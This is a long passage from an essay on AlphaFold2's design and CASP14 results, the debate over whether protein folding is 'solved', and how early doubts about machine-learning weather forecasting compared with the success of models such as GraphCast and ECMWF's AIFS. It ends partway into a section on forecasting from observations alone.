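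The network revises both tables in each of 48 successive blocks of calculation. It mainly uses attention, calculating for each item how much to draw on each of the others and then mixing in their information in those proportions. The pair table influences these proportions for the sequence table. The network also uses the sequence table to revise the pair table, through a learned version of looking for positions that change together. It multiplies the entries for two positions within each sequence, adds up the results over all the sequences, and uses the total to revise that pair's entry.

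The network also compares pairs with one another. Distances in a real object obey the triangle inequality,

d_ij ≤ d_ik + d_kj

so if amino acid i is close to k, and k is close to j, then i and j cannot be far apart. AlphaFold2 therefore revises the entry for each pair using every possible third position. Leaving out some scaling steps, one of these revisions is

new z_ij = z_ij + Σ_k a_ik b_jk

where z_ij is the entry for the pair i and j, and a and b are numbers calculated from the entries for the other two sides of the triangle. Nothing forces the entries to describe a possible shape, but the calculation makes it easy for the network to learn that they should. The early contact methods had gone wrong over the same three-way relationship, when two positions changed together only because both touched a third.

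The next part of the network produces the structure directly, without a separate minimisation. It represents each amino acid as a small rigid triangle of three backbone atoms. According to *AlphaFold2 and its applications in the fields of biology and medicine*, all the triangles start at the same point, facing the same way, and eight rounds of calculation move and turn them into place. The triangles do not have to join up into a chain during these rounds, so the network can correct one part of the protein without moving the rest. Finally, it calculates the angles of the side chains, which gives coordinates for every atom except hydrogen, and estimates its own error at each amino acid.

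The program then feeds its results back into the network and repeats the process. Jumper and colleagues followed two targets through four such passes. The network had the correct structure of a bacterial transport protein early on, but it changed the structure of a coronavirus protein called ORF8 several times and needed almost all of the passes.

In training, the program compares predicted and real atom positions from the viewpoint of each amino acid in turn:

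Loss = average over k and i of min( |x_i − x_i*|, cap )

Here x_i and x_i* are the predicted and real positions of atom i after lining up amino acid k in the two structures, and the cap stops a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating. Because every step from the sequence alignment to the coordinates is part of one network, training can adjust all of them to improve the final structure. DeepMind had trained the first AlphaFold's network only to predict distances and angles. In 2018, AlQuraishi and another group had built single networks that produced coordinates, but those used much less evolutionary information and were not competitive.

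To get more from the limited number of known structures, DeepMind also had a trained network predict structures for about 350,000 other sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and real structures. Jumper and colleagues report that this considerably improved accuracy, although training on the PDB alone already gave high accuracy.

### The physics that remained

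AlphaFold2's builders gave it some facts about geometry, but it does not search for the shape with the lowest physical energy. The shape of the rigid backbone triangle is built in, the network's calculations do not depend on which way the protein is facing, and late in training the network is penalized for breaking the links of the chain. After the network finishes, Amber, a conventional set of formulas for the forces between atoms, pulls the links into their exact shape. Jumper and colleagues found that this last step removes impossible details but does not improve the accuracy scores.

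In 2008, CASP's organisers added a category for refining rough models because they thought atomic accuracy would require physics or something like it. After the 2020 results, Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote that this assumption appeared to be wrong. No group that refined another program's model came near the accuracy AlphaFold2 reached directly.

It is harder to tell whether the network had learned some physics from its examples. Kryshtafovych and colleagues argue that it must do more than match patterns, because there are vastly more possible arrangements of atoms than the PDB contains. But the network also predicted the correct shapes for the parts of proteins that hold zinc atoms or haem groups, even though its calculation did not include the zinc or haem. A program that computed forces would have needed them, so the organisers doubted that the network had learned the forces in any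 ordinary sense.

### What happened in 2020

AlphaFold2's median GDT_TS was 92.4. By AlQuraishi's count, it had the best model for 88 of 97 targets. The organisers counted 96 targets and found that another group scored higher on only four. AlphaFold2 entered only 93 predictions, so it probably skipped most of the other targets where it did not come first.

Above a score of about 90, experimental errors make it hard to tell a better prediction from a worse one. About two-thirds of the targets had a model above that level. Even among targets with no recognisable relative of known structure, about 30% had a model above that level, and three-quarters had one scoring at least 80.

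AlphaFold2 was much more accurate than the runner-up. With the worst 5% of each chain excluded, its median backbone error was 0.96 Å, against 2.8 Å for the runner-up. The 1.6 Å figure in DeepMind's announcement covers the whole chain. With side chains included, the medians were 1.5 Å and 3.5 Å. For comparison, a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. On some targets the runner-up's model scored about 20, which is no better than random, while AlphaFold2 scored almost 90.

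By 2020 the other groups had overtaken the first AlphaFold, even though DeepMind had not released the code needed to copy it. Automatic servers, some of them open to the public, were about as good as the best entries of 2018. The field was therefore still improving at a good pace when AlphaFold2 moved far ahead of it.

Five of AlphaFold2's 93 predictions scored below 70, in some cases partly because of the experimental structures they were compared with. Two of the five structures came from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a method often used for flexible proteins. One of these proteins moves so much that it has no single correct shape. For the other, the best predictions fitted the original NMR measurements better than the published structure did. The other three targets were parts of larger complexes. One was a piece of a bacterial flagellum. The piece's shape depends heavily on the pieces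 around it, and the organisers had not told entrants how those pieces fit together. They did not consider this a failure of the calculation, but they acknowledged that the prediction was a poorer picture of the protein as it exists in the cell.

### Checks for leakage and luck

Group 427's results were so good that the assessors, who did not yet know who the group was, suspected cheating. At an online meeting in August 2020, the assessor Nick Grishin said the group either was close to solving the problem or had cheated somehow.

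Lupas and colleagues suggested a test whose answer could not have leaked, because nobody knew it. For almost ten years they had been unable to work out the structure of a receptor in the cell membrane of a heat-loving microbe, although they had X-ray measurements of its crystals. Such measurements record how strongly a crystal scatters X-rays in each direction, but not the relative timing of the waves, and an image of the atoms requires both. Crystallographers can work out the timing from a model of the protein if the model is already nearly right.

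The structure "could be solved readily" with group 427's models. Compared with the solved structure, these models scored around 80, and the next best scored around 55. The other groups' models had the right overall shape but too many local errors to be of much use.

Other successes make luck a less likely explanation. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that experimenters used CASP models to solve three difficult crystal structures in all, and to build an atomic structure from a blurred electron-microscope map. A model also exposed a mistake in one of the experimental structures, where the experimenters had assigned part of the sequence to the wrong place.

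In the spring of 2020, CASP groups also modelled ten coronavirus proteins whose structures were unknown. Experimenters later solved the structures of two, and DeepMind's models were by far the most accurate. Other groups had written programs to judge which models were best, but only one had ranked a DeepMind model first, and for only one protein. Before the experiments, the rest of the field could not have told how good DeepMind's predictions were.

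DeepMind ran its own larger test on 3,144 protein chains that had entered the PDB after it collected its training data and that did not closely resemble anything in that data. The median backbone error was 1.46 Å, somewhat worse than the 0.96 Å measured in the same way at CASP, but full chains are harder to predict than the separate compact units that CASP scores. David Baker's group at the University of Washington reported similar accuracy in 2021, using its own deep network. That result would be very surprising if AlphaFold2's success had depended on a leak.

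### The dispute over "solved"

CASP's press release of 30 November 2020 announced that artificial intelligence had found a solution to the challenge of predicting protein structure. In *DeepMind and CASP14*, Helliwell pointed out a note at the bottom of the release that limited the claim to single proteins or parts of them and called protein complexes "a next frontier". The organisers' later paper called the problem solved "at least for single, ordered, proteins". Many news reports left out such limits and said that AI had solved protein folding.

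Stephen Curry, a structural biologist at Imperial College London, objected within days. He admired the advance but made four main criticisms:

- Only two-thirds of the predictions matched experiment, and nobody could tell which ones until the experimental answers were available.
- Understanding a protein's chemistry or designing a drug requires atomic positions accurate to about 0.3 Å, far better than the announced 1.6 Å.
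- A network trained on known structures might struggle with unfamiliar ones.
- AlphaFold2 could not reliably predict complexes of several proteins.

Curry's criticism about not knowing which predictions to trust was the weakest, because AlphaFold2 estimates its own errors. The organisers scored those estimates 0.91 out of 1. Curry soon withdrew a comparison with a satnav that is right 67% of the time, because each prediction's GDT_TS score broadly reflects how closely it matches the experimental structure. The strong scores on targets without known relatives also partly answered his worry about unfamiliar structures.

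His points about accuracy and complexes held up better. AlQuraishi, who did call the problem solved, agreed that AlphaFold2 would not change drug design soon, though he thought predictions with errors of 3 or 4 Å would be accurate enough for many biologists. However, the program did not cause all of the remaining disagreement with experiment. In seven targets with small mismatched regions, 64 of the 105 amino acids in those regions lay close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal, which may have pushed them out of their natural position.

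Helliwell, a crystallographer at the University of Manchester, raised a related objection in December 2020. He argued that a protein's function depends on the positions of its individual atoms, not only on the path of its backbone. About a third of proteins also contain metals, which AlphaFold2 does not predict.

By early 2022 the published opinions were further apart. Helliwell, in *The protein folding problem is solved. But the debate continues*, describes two pieces from opposite ends of the range. One article declared structural biology itself solved, while a letter in *Science*, by Peter Moore and three other structural biologists, said that even the folding problem was not. Moore and his co-authors judged AlphaFold2's best models to be about as accurate as experimental structures at a resolution of 4 Å, which is too coarse to show chemical details. (Resolution describes how fine a detail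 the measurements can show, and is not the same as the error in an atom's position.)

Helliwell tested this on an enzyme he had studied as a doctoral student. He took AlphaFold2's model of the human enzyme and adjusted it to fit X-ray measurements of the sheep enzyme at 2 Å resolution. The remaining mismatch was 21%, which is normal for a good structure, and he estimated that such a model would have saved him about a year. His test shows that the prediction was an excellent starting point, but not that its atoms were in the right places before he adjusted them. The case was also easy, because the sheep structure had been public since the 1990s and AlphaFold2 may well have trained on it.

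Moore and his co-authors also objected that greater accuracy alone could not solve the folding problem, because solving it means calculating structures from the underlying physics and chemistry. Chen, Hassan and colleagues (2022) agreed in *Protein folds vs. protein folding*, comparing AlphaFold2 to skipping to the last scene of a film, which reveals the ending but not the reasons for it. Its 24 signatories included Jeffrey Skolnick, who had argued in 2005 that the PDB was already large enough to solve structure prediction. His two positions are consistent because the earlier one concerned only the final shape. Folding@home's *Protein folding and related problems remain unsolved despite AlphaFold’s advance* likewise accepts that AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's main structure but says that how the protein folds into it is still unknown.

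Kryshtafovych and colleagues replied to two versions of this objection. One was that a real solution should not need related sequences, since a protein folds without using information about its relatives. The organisers answered that, on the hardest targets of 2020, accuracy did not fall when fewer related sequences were available. That answer is incomplete, because Jumper and colleagues found in a larger sample that accuracy was lower with fewer than about 30 related sequences, although some predictions from a single sequence were still very good.

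Other critics wanted the program to reproduce the folding process, partly because they took Levinthal's paradox to mean that a chain must follow a special path. The organisers called that argument mistaken. The steady fall in a chain's free energy as it folds is enough to guide it, so a program can predict the final shape correctly without knowing a particular path.

Lupas and colleagues dismissed both complaints as "semantics", but also said that the wider folding problem includes how proteins fold, move and recognise their partners, none of which AlphaFold2 covers. AlQuraishi divided the subject into separate problems, from the shape of one compact unit to the path a chain takes as it folds. He thought AlphaFold2 had solved the problem for ordinary single chains with known relatives. He expected complexes and most other unsolved cases to need hard engineering rather than a new scientific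 idea, but thought solving the folding path might take 5 years or 100.

Much of the disagreement therefore came from using one name for several problems. That confusion does not explain Curry's point about accuracy or Moore's about chemical detail, which concern the same problem that the organisers called solved. Later writers have mostly distinguished between these problems. Agard, Bowman and colleagues (2022) apply "solved" to predicting structures in *Solution of the protein structure prediction problem at last*, and *Determinants of Protein Folding Pathways* (2026) calls that task "largely addressed" but treats how proteins fold as an open question.

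## The reasons given for doubt, checked against the results

The experts' predictions about machine learning were wrong, but most of the facts behind them were true. Some of those facts didn't matter for the task, and others still limit learned models in ways that barely affect average scores. The reasons for doubt about weather forecasting came mainly from Dueben, Bauer, Palmer, and Schultz and colleagues, and those about protein structure prediction came mainly from AlQuraishi.

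### Only forty years of weather records

The atmosphere never closely repeats itself, so nearly every situation will be new to a method that learns only from the past. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz searched five years of twice-daily maps of the Northern Hemisphere for repeats and found "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones", as quoted in *Probability distributions for analog-to-target distances* (Platzer, Yiou and colleagues, 2021).

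In 1994 Huug van den Dool worked out why. Suppose D independent quantities describe a weather map, and let α be the chance that two random maps agree closely enough on any one of them. The chance that they agree on all D is then α^D. For a 95% chance of finding at least one good match, the archive must hold about

L = 3 / α^D

independent maps, where 3 is roughly −ln 0.05. Take α = 0.1 as an example. If three quantities were enough to describe the weather, 3,000 maps would do, or about 40 years of records if a really new map came along every five days. With 30 quantities, the archive would need 3 × 10^30 maps. Van den Dool's own estimate, for matching a whole hemisphere to within observational error, was about 10^30 years. Collecting more data hardly helps. By Platzer and colleagues' formula, the typical mismatch shrinks in proportion to L^(−1/D), so with 30 quantities it takes about a billion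 times as many maps to halve it.

This argument is sound for forecasts made by matching whole maps, but networks don't work that way. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that matching copies the outcome of the nearest known case, whereas a network fits a smooth rule to all the cases together. If an outcome is a weighted sum of 30 quantities, 30 exact and sufficiently different cases are enough to work out all the weights, and the rule then holds for combinations that have never occurred. Copying the nearest case, with every quantity matched to within a tenth of its range, would take something like 10^30 cases.

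Real weather is more complicated than a weighted sum, but Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* that linear rules come close to describing how it changes over six hours. They trained five learned models in many sizes, and two of them, including GraphCast, did well even with a single layer in the main part of the network.

A network can also apply one rule all over the globe. Even a jet stream of 50 metres per second carries air only about 1,100 kilometres in six hours, so the weather at a place six hours from now depends mostly on the region around it. Each region on each date therefore provides a separate example. Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast on 39 years of maps six hours apart, which gives

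39 × 365.25 × 4 ≈ 57,000 maps

57,000 × 1,038,240 grid points ≈ 6 × 10^10 local examples

for each field, such as the temperature at one height.

These examples are far from independent. Grid points 28 kilometres apart usually lie in the same weather system, the points crowd together near the poles, and each map resembles the one before it. Dividing the Earth's surface into squares 1,000 kilometres on a side gives about 500 regions. Rasp and colleagues thought four decades might contain some 15,000 distinct global situations. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of 7.5 million distinct examples, about 8,000 times fewer than 6 × 10^10 but 500 times more than 15,000.

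The near-duplicates are also useful, because two neighbouring points in one storm may lie on opposite sides of a front and together show how the outcome changes when the inputs change slightly. The same rule has to work over Siberia and the Sahara, so a coincidence in one region's records is less likely to mislead the network. Hassanzadeh and colleagues describe a related benefit called translocation, in which a network learns about a type of event that is rare in one region from similar events elsewhere.

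Dueben and Bauer understood part of this in 2018. They preferred one network for all grid points, partly because training a separate network for each point would divide the data by the number of points. Their results supported this preference for more data per network. Going by the layer sizes they give, their global network had about 17 million weights to train on 67,200 maps, and it hardly beat a forecast of no change. Their local network had about 29,000 weights and some 125 million local examples, and did much better.

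Dueben mentioned the extra examples again in 2020, but only as an advantage for forecasts a few hours ahead. A ten-day forecast in six-hour steps is a chain of forty such forecasts. It was not obvious in 2020 that the full forecast would be accurate, because errors build up from step to step, but the data for training each step already existed.

The records were as short as the doubters said, but they were long enough. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) lists the training data of ten learned weather models, all of which rely mainly on ERA5 and use no more than about 42 years of it. Yu and colleagues also found that errors on a year left out of training kept falling as training went on. In the best case, they fell by a factor of 3.2 for every tenfold increase in the number of maps processed. The count includes repeated passes over the same maps, so the result doesn't show how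 much a longer record would help. But it suggests that Rasp and Thuerey, who thought they were near the limit of what the data could support, were still some way from it.

The shortage still matters for conditions outside the record. *ACE* (2023) trained a climate model on 100 years of weather simulated by a physical model, partly because reanalysis covers only the recent past and may be a poor guide to future climates. Dueben and Bauer had raised the same problem, with an ice-free Arctic summer as their example.

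### Chaos and growing errors

Chaos limits both physical models and neural networks, because small errors in the starting state grow until they ruin a forecast. A network that uses its own output as input adds a new error at every step. Chaos is a reason to doubt networks in particular only if they handle growing errors worse than physical models do. Palmer had argued that they would, because the small features that grow fastest look like noise in the records.

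Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that networks do miss much of this fast growth, and that their forecasts are probably better for it. In the simplest kind of chaos, an initial error e₀ grows at a steady rate λ:

e(t) = e₀ exp(λt)

If errors grow exponentially at a rate λ, each halving of the initial error adds the same forecasting time, ln 2 / λ. In the atmosphere, however, the smallest errors are thought to grow fastest, so each halving adds less time than the last, and even nearly perfect observations could not extend forecasts beyond a certain range. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect. Physical models reproduce it, but learned models, including GenCast, do not.

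To find out why, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks on an artificial atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. When a network received only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, its forecast errors grew about eight times more slowly than errors in the true system. Networks trained on every variable at every time step showed something like the butterfly effect, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times less accurate.

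The researchers then ran Pangu-Weather's four networks separately. The one with 24-hour steps made useful forecasts out to 9.3 days, and the one with one-hour steps only to 2.0 days. The one-hour network takes 24 times as many steps, so some of the difference must come from its own accumulated mistakes. But it also amplified tiny disturbances much faster, as expected from the artificial atmosphere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues propose that a network can learn the average effect of fast, small-scale processes without simulating them, and so avoids the errors they feed into the larger pattern.

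Chaos therefore limits all forecasts, but it was not a special obstacle for networks. The missing butterfly effect may still cause problems. Bonavita (2023), in *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*, expected its absence to make ensembles of learned forecasts harder to build than people assumed. GenCast, which lacks the effect, nevertheless outscored ECMWF's ensemble on most measures. Hassanzadeh and colleagues leave open whether the missing effect contributes to networks' trouble with unprecedented weather.

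### No conservation laws

Air and energy do not vanish, but nothing in GraphCast's training forces its forecasts to conserve them, and small losses can add up. Suppose a network loses 0.001% of the air at every six-hour step. After ten days it has lost 0.04%, which hardly matters, but it has lost 1.4% after a year and more than three-quarters after a century.

The objection that neural networks may not conserve mass and energy is stronger for longer forecasts. Networks without conservation laws could make good forecasts for ten days or more, but conservation remains a serious requirement for climate simulations. Schultz and colleagues also pointed out that physical models do not always conserve mass and energy exactly, and that the statistical corrections at the end of a conventional forecast are made without regard to physical consistency.

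A related problem did appear. Outside the tropics, wind blows roughly along the contours of a pressure map, at a speed of about

V = |∇Φ| / f

where ∇Φ is the slope of the pressure surface multiplied by gravity, and f depends on latitude and the Earth's rotation. Departures from this balance are fairly small but important, because they go with rising air and therefore with rain. Bonavita found that in Pangu-Weather's forecasts these departures faded faster than the main wind did, so the winds and the pressure field became less and less consistent with each other. Over the oceans, in a sample of a few days in September 2023, rising and sinking motions were about 40% weaker than in a physical forecast on a similar grid.

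The doubters were right that a network's forecasts might violate physical relationships, but this did little harm to its scores for Z500 and temperature. Such violations matter more to a forecaster who wants to infer rain from the wind field.

### Time steps that must shrink with the grid

A conventional model that passes information only between neighbouring grid boxes becomes unstable if a signal can cross more than about one box in a single step. If Δx is the grid spacing and c is the speed of the fastest signal, the time step Δt has to satisfy

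Δt ≤ Δx / c

Halving the spacing therefore halves the longest safe step. Dueben and Bauer thought something similar would most likely hold for networks. They also worried that standard archives did not store weather data at short enough intervals to train such a network.

If time steps had to shrink in proportion to grid spacing, their one-hour steps on a 670-kilometre grid would become two and a half minutes on GraphCast's 28-kilometre grid, and a ten-day forecast would take nearly 5,800 steps. GraphCast uses six-hour steps, so it needs only 40. Pangu-Weather, on a similar grid, can step forward a whole day at a time. This was the clearest case of a false premise, because the rule applies to methods that move information one grid box at a time, while GraphCast's long links let distant places affect one another within a single step.

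Dueben and Bauer knew that a network connecting the whole globe could take long steps in principle, but they expected the data and complexity required to become prohibitive. They also had some evidence from their own tests. They had little success with daily and six-hourly steps, then remembered the rule from conventional modelling, switched to hourly data and got much better results. It was reasonable to conclude that the rule carried over, but they had tested it only on small, simple networks.

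### Too few extreme events

Schultz and colleagues gave the example of very heavy rain in Germany, which occurs fewer than ten times a decade at any one place. A network trained on 40 years of records from one place would have fewer than 40 cases. Pooling records from many places helps here too. At the equator, an area the size of Germany would cover roughly 450 of GraphCast's grid boxes. At the same rate, those boxes would give up to 18,000 cases in 40 years, although a single storm could account for many of them.

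But pooling cannot supply an event stronger than any in the archive. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite several studies in which learned models failed on such events, known as gray swans, so the doubt about them still stands. Learned models can also get less exceptional storms wrong. Bonavita compared forecasts of Typhoon Doksuri, which struck in July 2023, made five and a half days ahead. Pangu-Weather predicted a central pressure of 986 hPa and the IFS predicted 957, while the true figure was 944. The lower the pressure, the stronger the storm. This is only one storm, but learned forecasts generally make cyclones too weak.

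### The need for built-in physics

Schultz and colleagues argued that a network forced to conserve mass can use its weights and training time to learn less obvious relationships instead of that rule. The successful models of 2022 worked without such constraints, but they don't refute Schultz and colleagues, whose claim was about the whole chain from observations to forecasts.

Those models also learned a great deal of physics from ERA5, whose maps gave them thousands of examples of how wind, temperature and pressure are related. Dueben and Bauer had mainly seen the drawback of training on reanalysis, writing that the quality of the physical model and its assimilation system would limit any network trained this way.

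Learned models nevertheless made better forecasts than the physical model behind their training data. This is possible because data assimilation corrects the maps in ERA5 towards observations. A network that learns to go from one corrected map to the next can learn part of those corrections too, and so avoid some of the physical model's systematic errors. Bonavita thought it reasonable to expect this, but did not settle how much of the networks' advantage it explains.

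To test how much physics the networks had learned, Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained one to run the weather backwards. Conventional models cannot do this because friction and mixing destroy information, and any small error grows rapidly when the equations run in reverse. The network made useful forecasts up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for a matching forward network. So a network can forecast well while following a smoother, more reversible atmosphere than the real one. However, other tests they cite show networks learning parts of atmospheric dynamics.

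Experts who said the network needed built-in physical laws were therefore wrong about this task. The system as a whole still depended on physics, however. Bonavita stressed in 2023 that the networks relied on a physical model and its data assimilation for both their training data and their starting states.

### The reasons about proteins

**The number of possible shapes.** Levinthal's argument resembles van den Dool's. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, the chain would have 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, possible shapes. No computer could try them all, and the about 170,000 known structures are a tiny sample of them.

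Levinthal's arithmetic is right, but it only rules out blind search. If a program could judge each position separately, it would need 300 trials. Real proteins are much harder because the positions affect one another, but they fold quickly, so something must narrow the search. His argument was never good evidence that predicting protein shapes was impossible, and AlphaFold2 does not work through a list of shapes.

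**The slow growth of the Protein Data Bank.** AlQuraishi was right that waiting for more structures would not help, but nobody had yet extracted all the information in the existing ones. As in weather forecasting, a model can get many training examples from each record by applying the same calculation throughout it. A chain of 200 amino acids contains 19,900 pairs, so 170,000 such chains would contain more than three billion. The pairs are not independent, and neither are neighbouring points on a weather map, but the model can still learn from all of them. AlQuraishi wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that experimenters had probably already found, at least roughly, every kind of short fragment that proteins use. A new protein was therefore likely to be a new arrangement of known fragments.

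**Proteins with few known relatives.** This reason has held up better. AlphaFold2 needed far fewer related sequences than earlier methods, but it still lost accuracy when there were very few. Based on a conference talk that gave few details, AlQuraishi guessed at how the program might manage with a small number. A single compact unit of a protein often has many more known relatives than the whole chain, so the program could work out each unit from a large set of sequences and then use the smaller set to arrange the units. Nothing in 2020 refuted his doubts about prediction from a single sequence.

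AlQuraishi had suspected that such high accuracy would require molecular dynamics, which simulates the physical motion of atoms. That was false for the final shape of an ordinary single chain. An earlier network called NEMO had taken about 200 small steps towards a structure, imitating a molecule moving to lower energy, and AlQuraishi thought it might have taken "the physics too seriously". He guessed that AlphaFold2 instead corrected bad structures through changes no real molecule would undergo.

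AlphaFold2 learned physics indirectly from its training data, as the weather models did, because every structure in the archive results from physical forces between atoms. AlphaFold2 also inherited the limitations of that data. Many of the structures come from crystals, so AlQuraishi thought it more accurate to say that AlphaFold2 predicts how a protein looks in a crystal than that it finds the protein's lowest-energy state. Explaining how a protein folds and moves may still require simulation.

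### Where the reasoning went wrong

The most serious mistake was to show that one method could not work and then draw a conclusion about every method. Van den Dool's figure rules out matching whole weather maps, and Levinthal's rules out trying every shape. Both numbers are so large that small improvements seem pointless, which may be why people found them so persuasive. Neither applies to a method that learns a general rule. Palmer made this mistake when he cited Van den Dool's 10^30 years as a reason to doubt neural networks. Dueben's remark about 40 years of data was milder but has the same weakness.

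Sceptics also made the mistake of extrapolating from small networks. GraphCast has more than a thousand times as many weights as Dueben and Bauer's local network. Schultz and colleagues had criticised other sceptics for this mistake. They also found that several studies had made simple networks look better than they were by testing them on data that overlapped with the training data. Size alone would not have been enough, though, since Rasp and Thuerey gained little by enlarging a network that predicted several days ahead in one step.

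Some doubters treated features of the old method as requirements for any method. Short time steps are the clearest example, followed by exact conservation over ten days and, for proteins, refinement by simulated physics. Schultz and colleagues had also warned that some criteria for a good forecast, such as consistency among its parts, might simply reflect people's experience with numerical models.

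The doubters also underestimated how much physics the training data already contained. Dueben and Bauer recommended starting with reanalysis because it was cleaner and more consistent than raw observations, and the successful groups did so. But Dueben and Bauer saw reanalysis as a first step towards harder problems, and did not expect a network trained on it to match the best physical model.

Finally, experts paid too little attention to what people outside their field might do. AlQuraishi, for one, did not foresee DeepMind's second leap. DeepMind trained AlphaFold2 on about 128 specialised chips for several weeks, which he called a lot by academic standards. Spending explains less of the success in weather forecasting. Google's researchers trained GraphCast on 32 chips for about four weeks, but *WeatherBench 2* lists another global model, FuXi, that took about eight days on eight graphics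 processors, and Keisler had needed only one. A weather centre could have afforded experiments on that scale. The outsiders mainly contributed experience with large networks and a willingness to try.

### In defence of the doubters

In mid-2020 it was reasonable to doubt that machine learning would succeed in weather forecasting, even though that doubt turned out to be wrong. The best learned weather models were still days behind ECMWF's, and making the most accurate one larger had brought little gain.

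Many of the doubters were also careful. Dueben and Bauer wrote that they had not tried every option and that even small changes to their network might have improved the results significantly. Dueben also helped build the benchmark that made the doubts testable. Schultz and colleagues called for more such benchmarks because they expected these to speed up progress.

The outcome is still evidence against the sceptics, especially those who made the most confident claims. Suppose one sceptic had given learned models a 20% chance of beating ECMWF's best single forecast by the end of 2022, and another had given them 1%. The models' success was 20 times more probable under the first estimate than the second, so it is much stronger evidence against the more confident sceptic. By this standard, Dueben's "Unlikely", with its very large uncertainty, holds up fairly well, but Palmer's statement that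 AI would never seriously compete at 7 to 10 days does not.

Palmer's argument about data also had a weakness that was visible at the time. Three months before his essay, Weyn and colleagues presented a network that made useful forecasts without finding a past day that looked like today. It had only a few decades of training data, far too little to contain good matches for whole weather maps. The network was well behind the physical models, so Palmer still had grounds to doubt that networks would catch up.

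The doubters have a stronger defence for proteins than for weather. By 2018 AlQuraishi already accepted that neural networks would drive progress, and he had put a date on his forecast and listed its assumptions. AlphaFold2 then depended on a new design that DeepMind had not yet shown to anyone. In weather, graph networks and training over several steps were already in the literature by 2020, so an outsider could have found much of what a better model needed by reading what the doubters and their colleagues had published.

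## What practical use has confirmed, and which doubts remain

Researchers tested the machine-learning weather models of 2022 mostly on weather from past years. Weather services now run such models every day to make real forecasts, and biologists routinely consult AlphaFold2's predictions. This regular use has confirmed most of the benchmark results and shown more clearly where the models still fall short.

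### Learned forecasts in daily service

ECMWF began running other groups' models in real time in early 2023. By October it had a prototype of its own, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), according to ECMWF's *Machine learning for numerical weather prediction*. AIFS was originally a graph neural network modelled on Keisler's work and GraphCast. The version that makes a single forecast became operational on 25 February 2025 and runs alongside the physics-based IFS (ECMWF, 2025). ECMWF says it was the first international weather centre to put a global learned model into operational service. An ensemble of 51 forecasts followed on 1 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025).

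For its ensemble, ECMWF tried GenCast's method of removing noise in stages, and also trained a network directly on the CRPS, a score that rewards a realistic spread of forecasts. The network trained on the CRPS was more accurate and needed less computation.

ECMWF reports that its machine-learning system outperforms physics-based models by up to 20%, both in single forecasts and in ensembles. The single forecast does particularly well on the tracks of tropical cyclones, and the ensemble improves surface temperature forecasts, among others. The 20% figure is the largest gain rather than the average. The system also uses about 1,000 times less energy to make a forecast, but this excludes the work of estimating the initial state of the atmosphere, which the conventional system still does.

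An upgrade in May 2026 added ocean wave forecasts to AIFS. In tests against buoys and satellites, *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) found errors in medium-range wave height about 10% smaller than those of ECMWF's physical wave model, a gain of roughly one day of lead time. On 4 December 2026, ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) introduced experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead, which match the skill of the IFS ensemble from week two to week six. Dueben and Bauer had been pessimistic about such long-range forecasts in 2018.

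The United States followed in December 2025, when its weather agency, NOAA, put a learned global model and a learned ensemble into operation. NOAA built the global model from GraphCast and runs it alongside its physics-based model. More than 12 of ECMWF's member states use and help develop the software behind AIFS, and Norwegian researchers have used it to build a model with extra detail over the Nordic countries.

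Google also runs a global model. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) compared it with AIFS in real time from 1 July to 11 August 2026. WeatherNext 3's upper-air errors were roughly 10% lower than those of AIFS during the first week of the forecast. Google's own staff ran the test, and it lasted only six weeks, but both models were forecasting weather that came after their training data ended.

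Learned models are not always more accurate than physics-based ones. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared wind speeds from ECMWF's two ensembles, the learned AIFS and the physics-based IFS, with weather station measurements and found that the IFS was sometimes more accurate. In earlier scorecards, AIFS was ahead in the tropics and north of them, but behind south of them.

Neither ECMWF nor NOAA has retired its physics-based model. ECMWF expects learned models to become the default for most forecasting, but thinks physical models are unlikely to disappear "in the foreseeable future". Physical models produce many more kinds of output, and they can generate training data where observations are scarce. ECMWF also wants them as a backup for unprecedented events, and asks how a learned model would handle a volcanic eruption's effect on the weather.

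### Still tied to the physical model

Dueben and Bauer doubted in 2018 that networks would compete. In *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting* (2026), they and three co-authors accept that learned models often make better medium-range forecasts. Their remaining concern is that these models still largely depend on traditional systems for training data and starting states, which they argue ties the progress of learned models to the slower progress of physical ones.

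When ECMWF was preparing to introduce a new version of the IFS on 12 May 2026, for example, the existing AIFS ensemble made worse forecasts when it started from the new version's analyses. ECMWF therefore had to retrain AIFS on trial data from the new IFS and replace both systems on the same day. In its upgrade notes, ECMWF (2026) states that "no observations are used to train" the new ensemble.

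Better starting conditions may not immediately improve a learned model's forecasts. *Bridging short- and medium-range weather forecasting with machine learning* (2026) describes a regional model trained on the output of an American physical model. When the researchers swapped its starting conditions, the results suggested that the network would tolerate worse ones but would gain little from better ones without retraining. In ECMWF's test, however, a better starting analysis improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts for about four days, so the problem does not affect every learned model equally.

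ERA6, the successor to ERA5, will come from a physical model too. ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026) says ERA6 will cover more than 75 years, with the first data due towards the end of 2027. Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis* reports that ECMWF's scientists are also exploring whether a network could reconstruct past weather from observations alone.

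Dueben and colleagues add that scores are improving more slowly after the first surge, while Rasp and colleagues see "continued accelerated" progress. The two views are compatible, since progress could have slowed since 2022 and still be about twice as fast as it was with physical models. Those models historically gained about a day of forecast range per decade, or 2.4 hours a year. WeatherNext 3 improved on its predecessor, published little more than a year earlier, by about 5% in the upper air, or about six hours of forecast range.

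### Forecasting from observations alone

In 2025 Allen and colleagues replied to Schultz and colleagues that the breakthroughs needed to replace the whole forecasting chain "are happening earlier than expected". Their system, Aardvark, has three parts:

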